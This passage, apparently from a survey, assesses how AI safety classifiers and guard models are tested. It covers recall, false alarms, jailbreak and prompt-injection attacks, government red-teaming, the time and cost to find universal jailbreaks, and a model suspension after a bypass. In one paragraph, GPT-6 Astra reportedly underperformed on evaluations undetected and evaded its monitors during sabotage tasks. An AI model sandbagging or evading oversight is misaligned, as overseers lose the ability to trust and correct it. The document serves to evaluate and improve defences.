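Prompt Guard 2 also has a different task and flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's separate label for instructions embedded in other material because it found detecting them too broad a goal to be useful. The 97.5% therefore doesn't show that the new version solves the problem on which the old one scored 71.4%. Even on jailbreaks, its recall was much lower in Fomin's tests, though at a lower false positive rate.

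### What OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, but its accuracy on individual policies is higher. If its errors were independent across policies, the score would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't state how many it used.

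On this test, the larger model scored nearly 14 points higher than the general model it was fine-tuned from. On two older public sets, its F1 was only about 2.5 points higher. The internal test may resemble the fine-tuning data more closely, or the public sets may leave less room for improvement. Both public sets have been available for years, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the models were trained on them.

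The report repeats OpenAI's statement that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. But it gives no scores for one, so a developer can't tell whether the improvement would justify collecting the labels.

Several other results in the report don't test classification, though they are easy to misread that way. OpenAI advises against using the models as chatbots, but it measured how well they resist jailbreaks in that role. The larger model avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the model recognises a jailbreak in someone else's conversation. The results in 14 languages are for general-knowledge questions, not for judging text against a policy.

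In one of the chat tests, OpenAI measured whether user messages could make the model produce a phrase that its system message forbade. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the general models they came from. A classifier faces a similar problem, because the text it reviews can contain instructions addressed to it. These results suggest that fine-tuning made the models somewhat easier to manipulate, but a direct test would measure how often instructions in the reviewed text change a verdict.

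OpenAI also warns that the model may misdescribe the policy it was given in its written reasoning. A human reviewer therefore can't assume that a persuasive explanation reflects the operator's rules.

### Warnings and measurements

The model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4 both warn that the guard "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks or prompt injection attacks". That is true of every guard, so the warning doesn't help a developer choose between guards or decide how much other protection to add.

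The Prompt Guard cards are more specific about the attacker but no more quantitative. Meta notes that anyone can download the guard and use published methods to write text that fools it. Meta still considers the guard worth deploying, because less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques that are easy to detect. It adds that elaborate prompts that get past a language model's safety training are often easier for the guard to spot. Both claims are plausible, but the card has no figures for either.

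For the second version, Meta changed how the classifier divides text into tokens, so that inserted spaces and broken-up words would be less effective. The card does not report scores with and without the change, so developers cannot tell from it how well the defence works.

Chi and colleagues' paper on Llama Guard 3 Vision is more useful to an operator because it gives miss rates before and after an attack. The card for Llama Guard 4, which replaced Llama Guard 3 Vision, has no comparable test.

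The first Prompt Guard's drop to 71.4% was also measured, but on a static test, so an attacker who adapts could push the figure lower.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

A system card describes several layers of protection, so readers have to check which ones were active in each test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026, the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. The card's jailbreak evaluations test the main model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, so their scores don't estimate classifier recall.

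The design of those evaluations would also suit classifiers. In the static test, automated attackers wrote a fixed set of harmful requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training. Scoring the two halves separately is more informative than reporting one total, since a classifier that scores 90% overall could be catching 100% of familiar attacks and 80% of new ones.

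In the adaptive test, attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI held these attackers out of training. It reports the model's success by number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the release, describes the other layers, which include offline misuse detection and classifiers that read the model's activations, which OpenAI added with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the main model's refusals, and the post gives no recall figure for the activation classifiers.

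The comparison may also overstate the newer model's advantage. According to the system card, OpenAI designed the prompts in its static tests to defeat earlier models, so we would expect those models to score lower.

The combined success rate of harmful requests has to be measured by testing the whole system, because the failure rates of separate layers can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier catches 90% of harmful answers in its own validation. If the failures were independent, 1% of requests would succeed. But if the classifier catches only half of the answers to requests that got past the model, 5% would succeed. The guards in Karne's tests showed a dependence in this direction.

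One result in the Astra card comes closer to such a test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 prompt injections against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026, so nobody had adapted them to Astra's safeguards.

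OpenAI also uses classifiers to watch for unauthorised actions by the model itself, monitoring both its reasoning and what it does. In adversarial tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. Astra also sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

*Path to Astra* gives less detail about false alarms. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It expects more of this friction at launch than it intends in the long run. The post doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so customers can't tell how often to expect interruptions. Anthropic, by contrast, has published the share of production traffic that its newer classifiers flagged.

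### Whether developers should withhold details

A card that lists recall by language or type of attack also shows attackers where a guard is weakest. For example, an attacker who needed 50 attempts to judge each of 20 techniques would have to make 1,000 attempts, any of which might get the account banned. A card that identifies the weakest spot could reduce this to 50.

This argument is strong for closed systems but weak for open guards, because anyone can download Llama Guard 4 and run those 1,000 attempts privately. Withholding its scores for each language would barely slow a determined attacker but would leave a developer building a Thai chatbot without information that the Llama Guard 3 card provided.

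A better reason to keep test items private, even for an open guard, is that public items can end up in the training data of later guards, whose scores then partly measure memorization. Bassani and Sanchez suspected this of the Granite Guardian models. A private benchmark such as Prompt Guard 2's avoids the problem, but outsiders can't check the labels or see whether the items suit the guard unusually well. A developer could let an independent tester inspect the items without publishing them.

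Describing a test reveals much less to attackers than publishing its contents. Anthropic's papers give the number of attacks on its classifiers, the hours people spent, the rewards and the number of serious vulnerabilities found, but Anthropic keeps the classifiers private. An attacker can learn from these figures that a bypass takes effort, but not how to build one. Developers can also withhold details of a successful technique until they have fixed the weakness. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which might let them report how serious a bypass was without describing it.

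There is therefore a stronger case for disclosing how a score was obtained than for disclosing every weakness. Four entries would make a guard's score much easier to judge.

| Entry | What the developer should state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test items | Who wrote and labelled them, their languages and kinds of harm, the share that is harmful, and how the scores were averaged | Whether the test resembles the reader's own traffic |
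| Overlap with training data | Which datasets, templates and attackers appear in both, with separate scores for those that don't | Whether the score reflects memory or performance on new text |
| Threshold | The false positive rate at that threshold, the harmless text used to measure it, and who chose the threshold and when | How many false alarms the stated recall would cost |
| Attacker's access | Whether the attacker saw weights, scores, verdicts or nothing, and how many attempts were allowed | Which attackers the result applies to |

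None of the five guards in the first table has all four entries. Prompt Guard 2 comes closest. Its card includes outside datasets and a false positive rate, but no adaptive test. The *Prompt Guard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation shows a workable format, with a table of scores that has columns for the threshold, the testing software and possible contamination, but doesn't specify dataset versions.

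A card should also list its revisions. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in September 2026 and listed the changes at the top, including a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. Without such a log, someone comparing two guards could use a number the developer has already withdrawn.

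## Independent tests of open guard models

Developers choose the tests they report in their model cards. Because anyone can download an open guard, outside researchers can test it on material its developer didn't choose. Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. He works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and developed none of the guards.

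Young tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a request as part of professional work, such as academic research or a company's security review. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and that Granite Guardian 3.2 may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

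### How much of the drop is a loss of recall

Accuracy counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and Young's two sets contain very different shares of each. The paper's dataset table gives a total of 510 harmless prompts, but its rows add up to 610. The counts in a later table of errors, which fit the guards' scores, imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and 10 of the 145 new ones are harmless. A guard that labeled every prompt harmless would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a gap of more than 30 points that unfamiliar attacks do not cause.

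Young reports each guard's recall on all 935 harmful prompts and its accuracy on the new set. For nine guards, these figures are enough to calculate recall on each set to within a few points. The results below are ranges because he doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
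|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
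| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B detected 21.8% of harmful prompts overall and scored 24.8% on the new set, so its recall did not clearly drop. The 26-point fall in its accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard detected 82.0% of harmful prompts overall, but its recall fell by more than 50 points on the new set. The three guards with the best public scores lost the most, which supports Young's warning about public benchmarks, even though his figures exaggerate the problem for other guards.

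A guard can have a small gap in recall between the two sets and still perform poorly. One that flagged prompts by tossing a coin would have 50% recall on both. Granite Guardian 3.2 detected about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones, so its stable score is weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar harm.

Some of the new prompts that Young labelled harmful read like ordinary questions. They include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign, and a bereaved customer's request for a refund after the deadline. A shop's chatbot might have to refuse the refund, but a safety classifier has no reason to flag the request. Young reports close agreement between his annotators, but they could still have applied a different policy from the one a guard model learned.

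Mislabelling would have to be very common to explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if the guard flagged none of the mislabelled prompts, at least 80 of the 135 prompts labelled harmful would have to be harmless for its recall on the new set to be 90%. The paper prints only some of the prompts, so readers can't count the doubtful labels.

Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges he can't prove it. His results suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. The guards misjudged 57% of the prompts in one public collection of real jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% in JailbreakBench, a standard public test, depending on the category. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to succeed, so they would probably have been harder even for a guard that had never seen the public ones. On 28 prompts with a business setting, the guards'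 combined error rate was 96.8%. Llama Guard 3 1B caught seven of these, so the other guards together caught only one or two.

### Guards that answered the request

Two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Young found this in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. When a prompt asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, Granite Guardian wrote the article. When a prompt told Nemotron to act as an unrestricted chatbot, it did. Young used software to flag long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand.

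Young suggests the guards reverted to the behaviour of the chat models they were fine-tuned from. The instruction format may also matter. When he tried seven formats, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no verdict his software could read. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the format, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

Young argues that a guard that writes the content it was supposed to block becomes a means of attack. In most systems, however, software reads the guard's output and the user never sees it, so the main risk is that the software treats a missing verdict as "safe". Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and, by Young's count, explicitly allowed only 12.5%, which appears to leave about 38% with no readable verdict. An operator who also blocked prompts with no readable verdict would stop about 88%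 of the harmful prompts instead of 50%, but would block about 34% of the harmless ones instead of 26%.

### Detectors that react to the disguise

Most of Young's new prompts disguise a request by putting it in a plausible setting, but some commercial and open detectors miss harmful requests even when they have no disguise. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with the BELLS benchmark. They did the work at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that campaigns for independent testing and doesn't sell a guard.

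The benchmark has 330 plainly worded harmful prompts in 11 categories, 330 borderline prompts and 330 harmless ones, plus more than 5,000 versions rewritten in known jailbreak styles. In early 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised systems and six general language models on these prompts. They gave the general models a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one.

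This table shows selected results. The paper's main table seems to have two column headings swapped. The figures it labels as adversarial closely match the average of the paper's separate results for plain requests. This table switches the headings back.

| System | Plain harmful prompts detected | Rewritten harmful prompts detected | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
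| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA, using GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |

LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training. In their tests on the plain prompts, Llama Guard 4 averaged about 63% recall across the categories, compared with 75% to 86% for the six general models. However, it detected 46.7% of requests for expert advice, while the general models detected 3% to 30%. Part of the difference between systems may therefore come from different definitions of harm.

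The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks and injections. A commenter made this point on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the paper. An operator who trusts the main model to refuse plain requests might want a detector only for disguised ones. More seriously, the post reports that some detectors flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The benchmark's overall score does not count these false alarms.

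The test may favour the general models in two other ways. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, although two human experts reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. Another commenter thought the harmless prompts, such as what to do about a snake bite, were too easy to show whether a general model flags too much. The same commenter noted that using a model to monitor itself would roughly double the computation needed.

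By the following year, the best specialised guards had caught up with general models on plain requests. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who declare no competing interests, tested 33 systems from 17 developers with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 0.0%. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took almost four times as long and detected 93.5%, which was not significantly different. Qwen3Guard also detected 95.8% of harmful answers. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so these figures don't show how the guard handles text that people disagree about.

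The jailbreak detectors still reacted to how requests were written. On harmless requests written as jailbreaks, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues tested only five specialised detectors on this task and did not include guard models such as Qwen3Guard, so the result doesn't show that general models are better than guard models at detecting jailbreaks.

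The models ranked differently again on prompt injections. PIGuard, which was vulnerable to Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, detected 92.1% of the injections in a fixed set, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The general models detected at most 69.2%, but they were instructed to check for harm, with no mention of injections.

### Biological tasks

Jailbreak detectors often respond to a prompt's wording, and guards can also respond to alarming subject matter. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six open guards on biology. LatchBio wrote the benchmark itself and, because it makes software for biologists, has an interest in guards that don't interrupt ordinary research.

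The 2026 test has 33 tasks with a concealed or dual-use danger and 40 routine research tasks. LatchBio placed each task's data, such as genetic sequences, directly in the prompt. Each guard judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. Two guards, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, received a written biosecurity policy, while the other four used their own categories.

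| Guard | Dangerous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 did best, but with so few tasks, even its 21-point difference between dangerous and routine work isn't quite statistically significant. Shieldstral had an AUC of 0.41, so it tended to score routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats. That could also be chance, but the result gives no evidence that Shieldstral can tell them apart. At the threshold where it caught the most threats, Shieldstral flagged 24% of them and more than half of the routine tasks.

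A guard that passed everything would have been right on 55% of the tasks, which is a higher baseline than the coin flip that LatchBio says most guards failed to beat. LatchBio also gives Nemotron's overall score as roughly 28%, but its separate figures for dangerous and routine tasks work out to about 52%. The rates in the table are more informative than either total.

The guards often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times on routine work and three times on dangerous tasks. When it flagged a dangerous task, it usually cited code-interpreter misuse, which suggests that it was reacting to scripts and data files. Five of the six guards refused a routine request for *Salmonella* engineering tools, and five refused work on a malaria gene drive. LatchBio suspects that disease names triggered these refusals. If so, the error is similar to flagging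 a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning was longer when it correctly flagged a threat, with a median of 343 words compared with 141 when it missed one. On routine tasks, its reasoning was longer when it was wrong. LatchBio offers a separate explanation for each case, but there is a simpler one. In both cases, the longer reasoning came with a decision to flag, so length may have little to do with accuracy.

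These tasks were probably very unfamiliar to the guards. LatchBio accepts this for some of them but argues that biological weapons are important enough that guards should cover them anyway. That standard is reasonable for a guard sold as protection against bioweapons. However, the tests don't measure how the same guards would handle a plainly worded request, since many of the dangerous tasks require an expert to recognise what a sequence or construct does.

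### Rankings that change with the test set

The larger comparisons disagree about which guard is best, and small choices in test design can change the result. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard ranks first by recall. But 73% of the harmful items come from one source, RealToxicityPrompts, which is web text labelled by an automated toxicity scorer. If the four sources counted equally, Qwen's guard would fall to sixth and Nemotron would lead.

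Qwen's guard fell behind mostly on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. It detected only 54.5% of them, while the next four guards in the overall ranking detected them all. EthicalEye, a small classifier, had the third-highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts, 71.5%, but only 6.8% on HarmBench. Harsh and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as consistent across sources. They work at Domyn, an AI company with no model among the fourteen.

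Further training doesn't produce a clear ranking of the guards either. In their GuardZoo benchmark, Mo and colleagues tested four fine-tuned guards on both familiar and held-out sources. The four had nearly equal F1 scores on the familiar sources.

| Fine-tuned guard | F1 on unsafe items, familiar sources | F1 on unsafe items, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3% | 36.9% |
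| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% |

Llama Guard had the lowest score of the four on familiar sources and the highest on the held-out ones. The differences on familiar sources are too small to mean much, but they are what a developer would see before deployment. Mo and colleagues are also promoting their own guard, RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to specialised classifiers. Its best F1 on the held-out sources was 66.3%, almost the same as Llama Guard's, but RouteGuard was better at naming the category of harm.

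Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts, so the benchmark weights the three F1 scores equally to keep that dataset from deciding the result. Its charts show missed harm and false alarms for each dataset, and it concludes that no single guard is best. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which developed several of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently. It also published the instructions it used, which matters because it had to write its own policy for three families of guards.

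### Findings that hold across the studies

The clearest finding shared by the studies is that a guard model's recall on one kind of harmful text poorly predicts its recall on another. Several of the studies include Llama Guard 4.

| Harmful text | Llama Guard 4's recall | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 92% | Harsh and colleagues |
| Dangerous biological tasks | 76%, with 55% of routine tasks flagged | LatchBio |
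| Plain requests in 11 categories | About 63% | Mariaccia and colleagues |
| Web text labelled toxic | 22% | Harsh and colleagues |

Meta's own figure of 69% for English replies falls within this range but would not have helped anyone predict the other scores. The tests use different policies, so the spread doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone, but an operator has to deal with all of it whatever the cause. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests avoid some of these differences and also show large losses, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on Young's 145 prompts.

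Several studies also found that classifiers relied on surface features. Jailbreak detectors flagged harmless requests because of their form, and guards flagged routine biology that mentioned a disease. These results came from different test sets and kinds of system, and they fit Karne's finding that guards respond to blunt wording.

Larger guards were not reliably better at their default settings. Harsh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the logarithm of a guard's size and its recall. In Mo and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma had an F1 about 20 points lower than the two smaller versions. But a larger guard may simply flag fewer inputs. In Young's tests, Llama Guard 3 1B had much higher recall than the 8B version, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B version. For a fair comparison,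 both would need to be set to the same false positive rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether a prompted general model beats a specialised guard. It did in the 2025 BELLS tests and in McKenzie and colleagues' pipelines, but Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard, matched the best general models on plain requests in 2026. The result seems to depend on the guard and the kind of attack.

Five of these seven studies tested only prompts. Only Waibl and colleagues report separate results for a model's answers, which they generated with one model and paraphrased with another. None of the seven ran an adaptive test against a guard, so a determined attacker could do better than these results show against every guard they tested.

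## Outside tests of safeguards on deployed frontier models

Anyone can download an open guard model and test it, but companies don't release the classifiers that protect their most capable chatbots. Outside testers can attack the product through its public interface or ask the developer for more access. Either way, they usually test the whole system, so a blocked request may be due to a classifier, the main model's own refusal or both.

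### What government testers receive

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test safeguards by agreement with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access both agencies had to its constitutional classifiers. They received prototypes before release, documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and the detailed policy, including specific forbidden requests. They also received versions of the model with different levels of protection, including none, which let them develop attacks in stages and compare jailbroken answers with those of the unprotected model.

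Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.5, and a rewrite lowers a harmful text's score from 0.95 to 0.70. A customer would see two blocked requests and couldn't tell that the rewrite had helped, but a tester with the scores could. An equally skilled attacker without the scores would therefore probably take longer to find a successful attack.

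Testers report a bypass, the developer changes the safeguards, and the testers attack the new version. Government testers found that adding certain false statements to a text could get it past Anthropic's early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic redesigned the system instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say what the redesign was, but exchange classifiers address a similar weakness.

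Because of these repairs, a published result often describes a system that has since changed. An operator also needs to know how long the next bypass would take to find and how long it would work before anyone noticed.

This kind of access depends on the developer and, increasingly, on governments. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic gave no organisation outside the US early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

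### Time to a universal jailbreak

AISI measures safeguards mainly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must work across a range of harmful requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

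An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required the expert to develop a new technique.

AISI doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made both, so the rise may partly reflect a difference between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies said that the latest models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours.

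Davies calls time a rough metric. One reason for caution is that a single team's time is a poor estimate of the fastest attacker's. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every minute of the search, the fastest of ten independent teams would need only 42 minutes on average. But most attackers are less skilled than AISI's experts and can't see classifier scores. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

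AISI researchers published an automated attack on closed models in 2026, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of the resources an attacker needs.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

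### The same model against different harms

Davies also compared attacks on a single model. Finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to developers' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests.

Classifiers are part of that investment, and some cover only one subject. A classifier trained to detect help with biological weapons isn't supposed to flag fraud. So the ten-minute figure probably measures the main model's own resistance, with little help from a classifier. It doesn't show that a classifier missed an unfamiliar form of the harm it was built to detect.

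The five-hour figure doesn't isolate the classifier's contribution either, because the developer may also have trained the main model more heavily to refuse biological requests. Testers could separate the two effects by repeating the attack with the classifier switched off. This should be possible, since Anthropic has already given AISI models with different levels of protection.

Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against than some other harms. AISI suggests that developers can more strictly block subjects that have few legitimate uses. But AISI also found gaps within individual categories, where a model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. A bypass time measured on one set of biological requests may not apply to another, let alone to fraud or hacking.

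Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to protect. A user can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. AISI's attacks on these models took about as long as its attacks on the less well-defended closed models.

### Cost as a measure

Researchers can also measure attacks by their cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the main models of four developers using only public access. They work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also helped build the open safeguard pipeline in *STACK*.

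The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. They then tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 requests per domain, then tested the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

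| Developer and model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These tests also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Biology was the best-protected domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table, which fits AISI's finding that developers have concentrated on preventing biological misuse.

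The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. They also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok at $24. The paper's more detailed estimate, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, is $206.

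### What finding nothing shows

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so if their sample is representative, about 300,000 of these could still be working jailbreaks.

An attacker who chose at random would still need to try at least about 330 combinations, on average, to find one. Someone with experience could do much better. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations and 46% of the expert's choices were. None of the expert's 500 choices was a universal jailbreak against Claude or GPT either, which is further evidence of their robustness, but one person made all of those choices, and many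 combinations shared the same techniques.

The tests were also static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would take too many resources, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against well-protected models. Their result doesn't contradict AISI's, partly because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks. AISI's report also covers earlier models.

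For a model in which it found no universal jailbreak, the paper estimates that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,200 per domain to find one, if one exists. The figure is best read as a rough guide. Under the paper's formula, it should vary with the price of a query and the number of queries per combination, but the paper gives the same bound for Grok and Gemini in biology, and for an attacker who skips the cheap first round of tests and so makes many more queries.

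Grading errors could also have hidden some jailbreaks. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the successes. At that rate, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even a technique that always worked would appear to work on 67% of requests on average.

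The same grading method found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3, so its miss rate probably varies between techniques. Still, the absence of any for the newer models is weaker evidence than it looks. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the reviewers checked 200 responses from earlier models and found no successful jailbreaks. This supports the claim that those models were robust, but without any successes, the reviewers could not estimate how often the grader would miss one on them.

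A model can still produce harmful content even if testers find no universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. They recorded 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers may not cover some of these categories, and a technique that works on a few requests can fail on most others.

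### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, and only for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safeguards had to keep its users from getting the same hacking ability.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

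Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

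Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, gives a fuller account of the bypass, which researchers at Amazon had reported. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

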